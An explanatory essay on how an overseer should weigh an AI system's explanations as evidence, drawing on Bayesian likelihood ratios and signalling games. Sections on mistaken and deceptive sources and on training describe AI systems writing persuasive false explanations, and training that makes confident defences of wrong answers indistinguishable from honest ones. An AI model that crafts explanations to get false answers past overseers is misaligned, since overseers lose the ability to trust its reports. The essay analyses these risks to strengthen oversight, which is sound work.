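# When an AI system's explanation is evidence an overseer can use

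## What makes an explanation evidence

AI systems now usually give reasons with their answers. A chatbot that recommends a treatment explains why, and a coding system that edits a file adds a note on why the edit is safe. The overseer is the person who then decides whether to believe the answer or act on it. The term comes from AI safety research and also covers an AI model that does this on a person's behalf. An explanation is any statement by the system about why its answer is right or how it reached that answer.

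Language models can write fluent reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones. An explanation should therefore raise an overseer's belief in an answer only to the extent that a mistaken or deceptive system would have been less likely to produce it than a correct and honest one.

Mathematicians ran into the problem in February 2026, in a case that Scientific American reported. A group of them had set up a challenge, First Proof, in which AI systems had to prove research results without human mathematical help. OpenAI posted ten solutions, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he and his colleagues thought six of them "have a high chance of being correct". Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. The magazine wrote that most of the submissions to the challenge looked like "a lot of very convincing nonsense".

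When a mathematician doesn't have time to check every line of an AI-written proof, her usual instincts are not much use, even if the definitions are in order and the lemmas follow one another sensibly. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the First Proof team, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the systems made mistakes no human who understood the words would make. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terry Tao of UCLA said that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers as well, and would emphasise the wrong things, "but AI has broken that signal". He said AI proofs "will always look convincing", whether they are right or wrong.

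### The likelihood ratio

Probability theory makes Tao's complaint exact. Start with the odds that the answer is right, meaning the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A belief of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a belief in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

odds after the explanation = odds before × P(explanation, if the answer is right) ÷ P(explanation, if the answer is wrong)

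The last two terms form the likelihood ratio, and the explanation can change the overseer's belief only through this ratio.

Suppose that, before reading the explanation, the overseer thinks the answer is 80% likely to be right, and that a system with the right answer gives a convincing explanation 90% of the time. How much a convincing explanation should change her confidence then depends entirely on how often a system with the wrong answer also gives one.

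| Wrong system gives a convincing explanation | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a convincing explanation | Belief after an unconvincing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 0.95 | 79% | 89% |
| 90% | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 86% | 50% |
| 9% | 10 | 98% | 31% |

If false answers come with such an explanation 90% of the time, as often as true ones do, the explanation is worthless as evidence, however good it is. This is Tao's situation. If the rate for false answers is 95%, the explanation should slightly lower the overseer's belief in the answer. This can happen because false answers are sometimes tidier and easier to defend than true ones.

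The last column matters as much as the one before it. In the 60% row, a convincing explanation raises the overseer's belief by six points, and an unconvincing one lowers it by thirty. She cannot expect, on average, to end up more confident than she began, so she is making an error if her confidence rises whatever the system writes. The drop has to be larger than the rise because she expects a convincing explanation 84% of the time and an unconvincing one only 16% of the time. Weighted by those chances, the two resulting beliefs average out to exactly the 80% she started with.

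The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, traced the working form of this idea to Alan Turing, who used this ratio for codebreaking in 1941 under the name "factor in favour". Good told Turing that it was essentially an application of Bayes's theorem. Good named the logarithm of the factor the weight of evidence, which is added to the initial log-odds to give the final log-odds. He also argued that the weight of a piece of evidence before a jury depends only on how probable the evidence was if the accused is guilty and how probable it was if he is innocent. Similarly, the length, polish and technical vocabulary of an explanation count only if they affect the corresponding probabilities.

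Turing measured weight of evidence in bans. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, and Good thought it was about the smallest weight that human judgment can perceive. The 80% prior is 6 decibans. The explanation in the 9% row adds 10 decibans, and the one in the 60% row adds just under 2. The one in the 95% row subtracts about a quarter of a deciban, which is too little for a person to perceive by Good's estimate.

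An overseer can add the weights of separate pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent of each other, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Ten plausible steps in one explanation do not meet that condition. If all ten are plausible because the system writes fluently, a system that could fake the first could probably fake the other nine, so the overseer has something closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

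*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) applied Good's measure to machine learning. It criticized the many methods that explain only a model's final probability, which combines what was likely beforehand with what the case at hand contributed. A chatbot that says it is 95% sure presents the same problem, because the overseer cannot tell whether strong evidence supported this answer or whether answers of this sort are usually right anyway.

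### Feeling convinced

"Convincing" in the table describes the overseer's feeling that she has understood. She can't get a likelihood ratio from that feeling alone. She needs to know how often she would have felt the same about a wrong answer, and she can't learn that by examining the feeling.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that explanations of an AI's answers made people more confident but not more accurate. They paid 27 people according to how many visual puzzles they solved, each a grid of patterns with one panel missing. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it, and could revise at each stage. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed with the answer (3.66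 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. Both the sample and the rise in confidence are small.

This does not hold for all explanations. When Cohen and colleagues gave other participants verbal logic questions from the American law-school admission test, those who read a model's explanation scored 72.5%, while those who saw only its answer scored 48.5%. One plausible reason is that the argument in each question was on the page, so readers could check the explanation against it and bad explanations were easier to spot.

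Empty explanations also affect AI overseers, but in a less expected direction, since they can make them reject more correct answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, half of them correct and half breaking one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with a step-by-step account of how the assistant had checked them. These accounts came from templates and had the same form for good and bad recommendations, so the presence of one had a likelihood ratio of 1 by construction and should not have changed the models' verdicts. In the most susceptible model, the share of correct recommendations wrongly rejected rose from 58% with no account to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed.

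Chen and colleagues describe the shift with two measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well an overseer tells sound work from flawed work, and the criterion is how much doubt it takes before the overseer rejects the work. The accounts changed the criterion but not sensitivity. The models caught nearly every error in all conditions, partly because they could always see the review that exposed it, but some began rejecting work on less doubt. The two frontier models tested hardly changed, so better models may not have this weakness. The result is still a reason not to treat an overseer's reaction, favorable or unfavorable, as a measure of an explanation's worth.

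People can also be justified in believing a result before they understand it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI model had settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, by showing that their solutions can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned very little from reading it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Their belief therefore rests on something other than a sense of having followed the argument.

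### Three hypotheses, three ratios

The evidence for OpenAI's proof was largely a computer check. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify that every step follows from earlier ones. A proof is far more likely to pass this check if the theorem is true than if it is false, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the answer being right is enormous.

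The written paper could still be wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), from a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, compared the written paper with the Lean code and found that they do not match. For example, the paper claims a stronger estimate in Lemma 8.6 than the code proves. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported, and OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, a mathematician who reads the paper to learn how the result came about may be reading about a different proof. The Lean check gives her excellent evidence that the theorem holds but almost none about the paper's argument.

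An explanation, then, can be evidence about at least three hypotheses, and they need separate treatment:

- the answer is right;
- the system reached the answer in the way it states;
- the system is honest.

The same explanation can have a different likelihood ratio for each of three claims: that the answer is right, that the stated reasons led the model to it, and that the model is honest. Suppose a lawyer asks a model whether a contract clause is enforceable and mentions that she thinks it is. The model agrees and gives a clear argument from precedent. Perhaps a good argument from precedent is three times as likely to be available when the conclusion is correct, in which case the text has a ratio of 3 for the answer being right. The ratio is near 1 for the precedents having led the model to its answer, because a model that had simply gone along with her opinion would have written much the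 same paragraph. For honesty, the ratio is 1 or slightly less, because a model built to flatter its users would produce the paragraph at least as reliably as an honest one. The lawyer can reasonably become more confident that the clause is enforceable, but she learns little about the model.

To find out how the model reached its answer, the lawyer needs a different sort of observation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes checking the model's answers to related questions, and counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict them. The lawyer could ask the question again without giving her own opinion. If the model relied on precedent, its answer should stay the same.

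How a system reached its answer has become a pressing question because of the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation on a hard problem, and each step becomes input for the next. Researchers introduced this in 2022 as a way of prompting models to do better at difficult tasks, with transparency as a side effect. Since OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024, developers have trained models to work this way.

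An explanation that a model writes after answering cannot have helped to cause the answer. It may be an accurate report or a rationalisation. A chain of thought can be part of the cause, so it has a better claim to be evidence of how the model reached its answer. But the model may have settled on its answer before writing the chain, or it may do work that does not appear in the chain. The overseer still has to ask how often a model that reached its answer another way would have written the same chain. Experimenters have begun to measure this for real models.

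### Mistaken and deceptive sources

So far "a wrong system" has meant both a system that is mistaken and one that deceives. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume distinguished the two in *Of Miracles*. When someone told him of a dead man restored to life, he wrote, he would consider whether it was more probable that this person should "either deceive or be deceived", or that the event had really happened. He argued that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish".

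Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, credits Hume with seeing that testimony has to be weighed against how improbable the event was to begin with, which people readily forget when a medical test for a rare disease comes back positive. He also uses a lottery example to show that Hume's maxim is wrong as it stands. A newspaper clerk records the winning number each week, getting it right 99 times in 100 and otherwise writing another number at random. A woman reads that her ticket, one of 10,000, has won (the result is the same for any number of tickets). Her chance of winning was 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a misprint is 1 in 100, so by Hume's maxim she should not believe the paper. In fact she should be 99% confident that she won, because a misprint could have shown any of thousands of numbers, and the chance of a misprint showing her number was about one in a million.

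Millican repairs Hume's test by considering the specific false report. Testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not only if it is of a kind for which a false report *of that very event* would be less probable than the event itself. This brings Hume's test close to the likelihood ratio, whose denominator is the probability of this report given that the event did not happen.

A malicious clerk might also be right 99 times in 100, but on the remaining occasion print this woman's number on purpose because he wants to see her celebrate. The chance of a false report that names her ticket then rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, so on reading the paper she should be about 1% confident that she has won. He has the same error rate as the careless clerk, but he aims his errors at the reader instead of scattering them.

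A wrong AI system can resemble either clerk. If it is mistaken, whatever led it to the wrong answer will often damage the explanation as well. That was the basis of the signal Tao described: the incompetence behind a false theorem also showed in the prose. A mistaken system has to stumble on an argument that happens to hide an error it has not noticed. A deceptive system has no such handicap. It can start from the false conclusion and look for the text most likely to get it past the reader, and unless lying costs it something, nothing holds it back. (The word "deceptive" need not imply a mind with intentions. It is enough that training, or a user's instruction, has selected the text for its effect on the reader and not for its truth.)

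Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, showed how little effort it takes to produce deceptive explanations that resemble honest ones. They gave GPT-3, an early language model, a statement and had it complete both "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because...". After some filtering, the honest and deceptive explanations did not differ measurably in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. One published pair concerns the statement that the black box in a plane is black. In the explanation labelled "honest", the box is painted with a matte black, corrosion-proof aluminium paint; in the one labelled "deceptive", it is painted bright orange so that searchers can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are orange, so the labels were published the wrong way round, even though each of the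 researchers had independently checked the explanations for truth.

The possibility of deception changes the calculation in the 80% example. Suppose an honestly mistaken system gives a convincing explanation only 9% of the time and a deceptive one 95% of the time, and that one wrong answer in ten comes from deception. A wrong system then gives a convincing explanation 17.6% of the time, so the likelihood ratio drops from 10 to about 5, and the overseer's confidence in the answer rises to 95% instead of 98%. The explanation is still useful, but it also raises the probability that the system is deceptive from 2% to 2.5%. Among wrong answers, honest mistakes outnumbered deceptions nine to one before the explanation, but deceptions are slightly in the majority afterwards. If half of all wrong answers came from deception, the same explanation would raise the overseer's confidence to only 87%.

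An overseer who has learned from experience that good explanations go with good answers needs to know what kind of errors she saw. If nearly all of them were honest mistakes, she can fairly estimate the 9% but not the 95%.

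## Game theory: when free or costly statements can be believed

An overseer who has seen only honest mistakes has no record of how often a deceptive system would produce a given explanation. She may still be able to work this out from what the system would gain by being believed and what it would have to give up to produce the explanation. Economists and biologists reason this way using a model called the signalling game.

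The game has two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't, which game theorists call the sender's type. When the receiver is an overseer, the type might be whether an answer is right or whether the system that gave it is honest. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver uses it to form a belief about the type and then acts. Her action affects both players. They are in equilibrium when neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

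In a separating equilibrium, different types of sender send different messages, so the receiver can infer the sender's type from the message. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message. If honest and deceptive systems both attach a careful explanation to every answer, the explanation is certain either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the overseer should ignore it. Many cases fall between the two. For example, if every honest system gives a careful explanation and so do three in five deceptive ones, the ratio is about 1.7 in favor of honesty.

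The overseer's behavior can also change the ratio. Suppose she notices that good code changes tend to come with a list of the tests the system ran, and starts approving any change that has such a list. A system that ran no tests now benefits from including a list, and if writing one takes no effort, she should expect to see one with every change.

These models usually assume that the sender knows its own type, so they say more about deception than about honest mistakes.

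### What free talk can convey

Most of what a language model writes in support of its answers is cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and that the reader can't check. Cheap talk can still be informative, as a minimal example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows. The world is in state A or state B with equal probability, and only the sender sees which. Both players earn 1 if the receiver's action matches the state and 0 otherwise. If the receiver guesses, they each earn 0.5 on average. If the sender can transmit one of two free symbols, they can each earn 1 every time, and the sender has no reason to lie because a lie would hurt it as much as the receiver. Dean's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2017) give a bomb disposal squad as the obvious real case.

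Even with identical interests, there is a second equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling. The sender's symbols are unrelated to the state, and the receiver ignores them. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, because the receiver would ignore informative symbols and would learn nothing from attending to uninformative ones.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how this failure could harm an overseer. A warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf. Its sensors can detect a broken shelf bracket that the human operator can't see. A safe retrieval is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one costs 840. She thinks a hazard is 30% likely, so the retrieval is worth 49 on average and she would let it proceed. Sending an alert costs 100, so the robot has no reason to send one if she would treat it as uninformative.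 It therefore stays silent even when the bracket is broken and brings down the stack, although it shares her goals entirely. If both understand that the robot sends an alert only when it has found a hazard, she stops the retrieval when she receives one.

The alert wouldn't have to be very reliable. With Tong's numbers, the operator should stop the robot once a hazard is more than about 34% likely, so an alert with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would be enough to justify stopping. But if the robot sent an alert before every retrieval, the ratio would be 1, which is why Tong suggests making alerts scarce. The model is theoretical, and because it assumes shared goals, it offers no protection against a deceptive robot.

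### When interests differ

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what free statements can convey when the two players want somewhat different things. To restate the standard example for an AI system, suppose a coding system knows the quality θ of a change it has written, where θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The overseer reads the system's account of the change and gives the change a rating, y. She wants the rating to equal the quality, so her loss is (y − θ)². The system does best when the rating is a little too high, perhaps because its training rewarded good ratings, so its loss is (y − θ − b)², where b is its bias.

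With a bias of 0.1, the system can't credibly report exact numbers. If the overseer took its reports at face value, a system whose change had quality 0.5 would report 0.6. If she learned to subtract 0.1, it would report 0.7, and no discount would stop it from exaggerating.

A coarser report can work. Let the system report only "low" or "high", with a boundary at some quality c. An overseer who hears "low" knows that the quality is between 0 and c, and her best rating is the average, c/2. If she hears "high", her best rating is (1 + c)/2. A system with a change exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between these ratings, or systems just to one side of it would switch messages. Its ideal rating, c + b, therefore has to lie halfway between them:

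c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = ¼ + c/2

This gives c = ½ − 2b, so for a bias of 0.1 the boundary is 0.3 and the two ratings are 0.15 and 0.65. A system whose change has quality 0.29 would ideally like a rating of 0.39, which is closer to 0.15, so it truthfully reports "low". At quality 0.31 its ideal rating is 0.41, which is closer to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "high". The system can credibly tell the overseer only whether the quality is below or above 0.3. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the boundary falls to zero and only babbling remains possible.

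With more than two messages, the same indifference condition makes each interval wider than the one below it by 4b. This limits how many intervals fit between 0 and 1. The maximum is the largest whole number N for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several biases. The last column is the overseer's average squared error as a share of what it would be if she heard nothing.

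| Bias | Distinct messages | Boundaries | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

Free talk is thus informative as far as interests agree. Crawford and Sobel proved the partition result for a much wider class of preferences, and showed under further assumptions that the receiver does better as the players' preferences become more similar. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in one of the proofs and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

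The length and eloquence of the explanation don't enter the calculation. If a system with a bias of 0.1 writes two thousand words about its code, they convey only what "low" or "high" would. Dean points out to his students that the sender could just as well use the names of football teams.

However, "low" is more informative than "high". It places the quality within a range of 0.3, while "high" places it within a range of 0.7. If the overseer wants to know whether the quality is above 0.5, "high" favours that with a likelihood ratio of 2.5, while "low" rules it out. So when a system tends to praise its own work, its criticism of that work is more informative than its praise.

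In practice an overseer won't know an AI system's bias to one decimal place, and that bias may vary from task to task. She can use the model to judge which way to discount a report and roughly how much precision to trust in it, but she shouldn't expect a sharp boundary at 0.3.

### Reporting rules fixed in advance

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender chooses its message after seeing the state. The result changes if the sender can commit beforehand to a way of reporting, a case economists call Bayesian persuasion. Garrido-Merchán counts frozen weights, the fixed parameters of a trained model, as one form of commitment in machine learning.

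One example of persuasion is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. An investigation that always found the truth would convict 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, but a "guilty" report still raises the probability of guilt to 50%, so she convicts. This doubles the conviction rate to 60%.

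The report has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3, the smallest that will persuade this judge. If she required 90% certainty, the prosecutor's best investigation would report only one in 21 innocent defendants as guilty, and the ratio would be 21 to 1. The overseer's standard matters in the same way when an AI system is tuned to win approval, because a lax overseer gets explanations that are only just good enough to be worth accepting. A stricter standard helps only if the overseer can find out how often the system defends wrong answers, as the judge can find out how often the investigation reports innocent defendants as guilty.

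Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, ranks Bayesian persuasion as the most trustworthy of three patterns of communication between people and AI, above cheap talk and disclosures that users can verify. The prosecutor's example is a reason to doubt that ranking. When the sender commits, the receiver knows how to interpret a report, but the sender still decides how much the report reveals.

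### Messages that cost something

A sender whose free statements aren't believed may be able to do something costly instead. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers could learn anything from a degree even if education didn't make workers more productive. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. Employers can't tell which group a worker belongs to, but they can see the worker's level of education, y. The cost of reaching that level, including effort and time as well as money, is y for the less productive group and only y/2 for the more productive group.

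Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* costs a less productive worker y* and a more productive worker y*/2. The less productive worker skips the education if 1 is more than 2 − y*, and the more productive worker gets it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. If y* is 1.5, a less productive worker would net 0.5 with the education and a more productive worker 1.25, compared with 1 without it. Only the more productive workers then get the education, so employers are right to treat it as evidence of productivity.

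For a costly message to be credible, it must cost a trustworthy sender less than the benefit of being believed, and an untrustworthy sender more. A high cost alone is not enough. Spence noted that if education cost high- and low-productivity workers the same, both groups would respond to the offered wages in the same way, and the employer would learn nothing from their education.

The condition explains how AI made the signal that Terry Tao described unreliable. A well-organised proof used to be much easier to write for someone who understood the mathematics than for someone who didn't, but a language model can write one for a true statement or a false one about equally easily.

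Spence's equilibrium also depends on feedback. Employers eventually find out how productive their workers are, so they would drop a mistaken belief about education. An overseer who never learns which answers were right could keep rewarding a worthless signal.

Separation can also be wasteful. Any y* between 1 and 2 separates the two groups, and a higher one only raises the productive workers' signalling costs. The less productive workers earn 1, which is less than the average wage they would get if nobody signalled.

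### Making lies expensive

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that honest signals need not themselves be costly, because signals are kept honest by the cost a sender would incur for a false one. In their simplest example, an animal can advertise any quality up to its true one at no cost, but dies if it advertises more. Every animal then advertises exactly its true quality, and none incurs a cost.

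Lachmann and colleagues compare the peacock with the sparrow. A peacock's tail takes a lot of energy to grow and carry, and biologists usually explain it as a costly signal of good genes. A male sparrow's black bib advertises how well he fights and takes almost no energy to produce, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate. The sparrow is the classic example, though a somewhat contentious one. Lachmann and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the signal can be verified. A sparrow can test a rival by approaching him or starting a fight, whereas a peahen can't inspect the genes of her future chicks.

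They argued that biologists should test the theory by altering signals and seeing what happens to the animals. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* reports such a test on a cooperative fish, in which researchers changed the brightness of a stripe on the fish's face. Other fish punished false signals in both directions, with darkened fish receiving 2.6 times more aggression than controls and paled fish 1.5 times more.

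People often penalise some false statements more than others. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a dealer selling a car that does 20 miles to the gallon. A buyer who was told it does 30 will be angry, but one who was told 10 probably won't be, although both figures are false. If an overseer penalises only the errors that hurt her, the penalty gives an AI system no reason to avoid other inaccuracies.

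Punishment also harms honest senders when the receiver makes mistakes. Suppose a system gains B if the overseer believes its claim, and a later check flags a false claim with probability d and a true one with probability e. Each flag brings a penalty F. The penalty deters lying if dF is more than B, and honest claims are still worth making if eF is less than B, so F must lie between B/d and B/e. If the check catches 20% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of true ones, any penalty between 5 and 50 times the gain works. The top of the range divided by the bottom is d/e, the likelihood ratio of a flag. A heavier penalty can make up for a low detection rate, but no penalty works if the check flags true and false claims equally often.

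Later research has moved further away from cost itself as the explanation for honest signalling. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) argue that *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes a laboratory game that tested the two accounts against each other with human players. The results supported trade-offs that differ between high- and low-quality senders.

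### What could be costly for an AI system

A language model can add a page of confident argument with very little computation, so an explanation's length and fluency are not good evidence that it is true. Putting a cost on each word wouldn't help. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a man who asks a relative for food in a language of six words. If the word "two" were costly enough to stop him from asking for two goats when he needs one, it would be too costly to use when asking for apples. The cost has to depend on what the whole sentence claims, since true and false claims use the same words.

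A limit on **computation** could more plausibly separate true conclusions from false ones, because finding a convincing argument for a false conclusion may take more attempts. But the separation shrinks quickly as computing power grows. Take the earlier system whose explanations convince the overseer for 90% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones, a ratio of 10. Now let it write ten independent drafts and submit one only if it would convince her. A wrong answer gets through 61% of the time and a right one almost always, so the ratio falls to about 1.6. With 25 drafts it is 1.1. The user or the developer usually pays for the extra drafts, so the expense need not deter the system. The effort needed to produce a signal also tends to fall, as Lachmann and colleagues observed of animals, because senders that find easier ways to produce it do better.

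An overseer can also ask many related questions and look for contradictions, as in cross-examination. Staying consistent is easier for a witness who only has to report what happened than for one who has to maintain a false story. Suppose each question leads a deceptive system to contradict itself 5% of the time and an honest one 1% of the time. If the questions are independent, an honest system has a 61% chance of answering fifty of them without a contradiction, and a deceptive one has an 8% chance. A record with no contradictions therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 8 in favor of honesty.

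The independence is doubtful, however, because a system that can see its earlier answers can fit later ones to them, and copies of the same model may all tell the same lie. Consistency is also weak evidence that an answer is right, since a system with a settled false belief can be consistent. The overseer also can't simply fail every system that contradicts itself, because on these numbers she would fail 39% of honest ones.

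**Penalties in training** come closest to what sparrows do. A developer checks a sample of the model's statements and adjusts the model to make the kinds that fail less likely. The penalty depends on what a claim means, so the model can make true claims without being penalised. But training can discourage only the falsehoods that the check detects, and it may teach the model to write falsehoods that pass. Punishing errors that a model can't recognise as errors may teach it to hedge everything. A sparrow with a false bib also risks a fight every day, whereas the developer's penalties stop before the model is in use. After that, they deter false statements only through the habits they left behind, which may not carry over to situations unlike the training.

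The developer or customer can also withdraw a system that misleads people. **Loss of deployment** gives a company that expects to sell models for years a reason to care about its reputation. Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, so he relied on education costs instead. A particular version of an AI model may be closer to those applicants, because its developer will soon replace it however it behaves. Withdrawal can also discourage honesty, if a customer drops a system when it admits a serious error but not when it hides one.

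Lachmann and colleagues expected people to use costly signals when they deal with each other only once, when no one can verify the claim, or when the gain from a lie exceeds any likely sanction. An AI system that makes a single, irreversible decision in a field its overseer doesn't understand could meet all three conditions, and none of these candidates would then protect her much.

Hila applies the distinction between cheap and costly signals to AI and is similarly pessimistic. Hila argues that high-quality output should be a costly signal of competence, but that easily made imitations weaken the signal and leave the user to verify the output. How hard that is depends on how well she knows the subject and understands AI. The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't measure how much imitations weaken the signal. Claims that a receiver can check avoid much of the problem, and economists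 treat them as a separate class in which a sender may withhold information but not lie.

### Whether a model is a player at all

The senders in all these models pursue an interest. A language model may have no interests, so a critic could object that analysing its explanations as moves in a game wrongly assumes that it schemes. Hila similarly thinks that classical game theory's assumption that every player has beliefs and desires can't extend to AI. Hila still uses the games, but treats an AI's "defection" from its user's goals as a disposition produced by its data and training rather than an intention.

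The founding papers on signalling don't assume that the sender intends to signal. Spence remarked that a student "need not think of himself as signaling" when he gets an education; he only has to respond to the wages on offer. Sparrows' bibs are signals that evolved by natural selection. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* models agents that have no memory and no interest in their own truthfulness, but will punish an agent that has deceived them. Reliable signalling still develops if the punishment is harsh enough; otherwise, some deception persists.

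Training can select among a model's explanations in a similar way. Suppose that when a model's answer is wrong, half of its explanations admit some doubt and half defend the answer confidently. Raters who can't tell that the answer is wrong approve 60% of the confident explanations and 30% of the doubtful ones. If each round of training makes explanations more common in proportion to how often raters approve them, the odds of a confident explanation double every round. After five rounds, 97% of the explanations for wrong answers are confident, and they look much like the explanations for right answers. The result is close to a pooling equilibrium, although neither the model nor anyone else intended it.

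The same process can also lead the model to admit doubt. If the raters checked more carefully and approved only 15% of the confident defences, then after five rounds 97% of the explanations for wrong answers would admit doubt. The model's explanations would then separate its right answers from its wrong ones, again without any intention to be honest.

Garrido-Merchán writes that an informative way of communicating that is not an equilibrium "will not survive training, whatever the architecture". This claim goes further than the theorems he relies on, which identify the equilibria but don't prove that training will reach one. His monograph also covers results showing that learning systems can't in general be relied on to converge to an equilibrium.

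Real training runs for a finite number of steps and starts from a model that learned to write from human text, so the model may have habits of candor or bluster that its rewards don't account for. Its explanations can therefore be more informative than the incentives alone would predict, particularly if nobody has trained the model to make them persuasive. An overseer who knows that a developer rewarded explanations for winning approval has reason to expect pooling, and should give the same text less weight than if the developer had not rewarded explanations at all.

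## Theory: explanations the overseer can check

An overseer who can check a system's claims depends less on its incentives. But the more she can work out for herself, the less she can learn from an explanation. If she had all the information the system used and could reason about it perfectly, the explanation would add nothing to what she knew about the answer. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove this for any explanation that a program computes from a model's inputs and prediction.

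### What an explanation adds to the inputs

One of their examples is a physician deciding whether to order an invasive biopsy. She has the patient's records and chest X-ray, a model's risk score, and an explanation of the score, such as a map of the parts of the X-ray that influenced it most. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and not ordering a biopsy scores 0.5.

For any set of information V, let R(V) be the average score of an ideal reasoner who has V, knows how often each observation goes with disease, and always takes the best action. The proposition is:

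R(inputs, prediction, explanation) = R(inputs, prediction)

The proof uses the idea of a garbling, a signal made by processing another signal without looking at the truth again. A summary of a document, for example, is a garbling of the document. Processing can lose information but can't add any, and the statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s that nobody can make better decisions with a garbling than with the original. Guo and colleagues apply his theorem in both directions. Anyone with the inputs and the prediction can run the explanation program to get the explanation, and anyone with all three can discard the explanation. Each set is therefore a garbling of the other, so neither can lead to better decisions than the other.

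The likelihood ratio gives the same result. For a given X-ray and risk score, the program produces the same explanation whether or not the patient is ill, so the explanation has a probability of 1 in both cases and the ratio is 1. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but the ratio is still 1 as long as the random draws are independent of the truth.

It also follows that if the physician has all of the model's inputs, the prediction is redundant as well. The ideal reasoner, unlike any real physician, already knows the full statistical relationship between X-rays and disease, which the model had to learn from training data.

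The proposition therefore doesn't rule out explanations helping overseers who can't extract everything from the inputs. Suppose a system claims that 8,633 is not a prime number. An ideal reasoner could work this out from the number alone and needs no explanation. Most people can't see the answer, but if the system adds that 8,633 is 89 × 97, they can check it in a minute. A prime has no such factors, so the explanation gives them excellent evidence.

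How much an overseer can gain from an explanation depends partly on what she already knows. Guo and colleagues describe one reasoner who sees only a blurred version of the inputs, and another who forms good beliefs but acts on them badly. An explanation can help both. A third knows nothing about how the inputs or the predictions relate to the truth, and an explanation can help that one only if it directly states something like the probability that the answer is right. For example, "89 × 97" would not help someone who had never heard of multiplication.

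The inputs also limit how much an explanation can help. In the biopsy example, an ideal reasoner scores about 0.12 higher with the inputs than without them, an improvement of roughly a quarter, and no explanation computed from those inputs could raise the physician's score above that level. If the inputs provide little information about the truth, there is no point in testing explanations of them.

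An improvement in people's decisions doesn't show that the explanation contained information, either. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study of fake hotel reviews, they found that randomly highlighted words were associated with a 7-point gain in accuracy, compared with 10 points for real highlights. But an explanation can be designed to point people to information they haven't yet used. One that Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) built in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* reduced people's errors more than a standard explanation did.

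The proposition also doesn't cover facts about the model itself. An X-ray contains no information about how the model reached its score or what its developer trained it on. If the overseer's question is about the model, an explanation that draws on its internal workings can give her information that isn't in the inputs.

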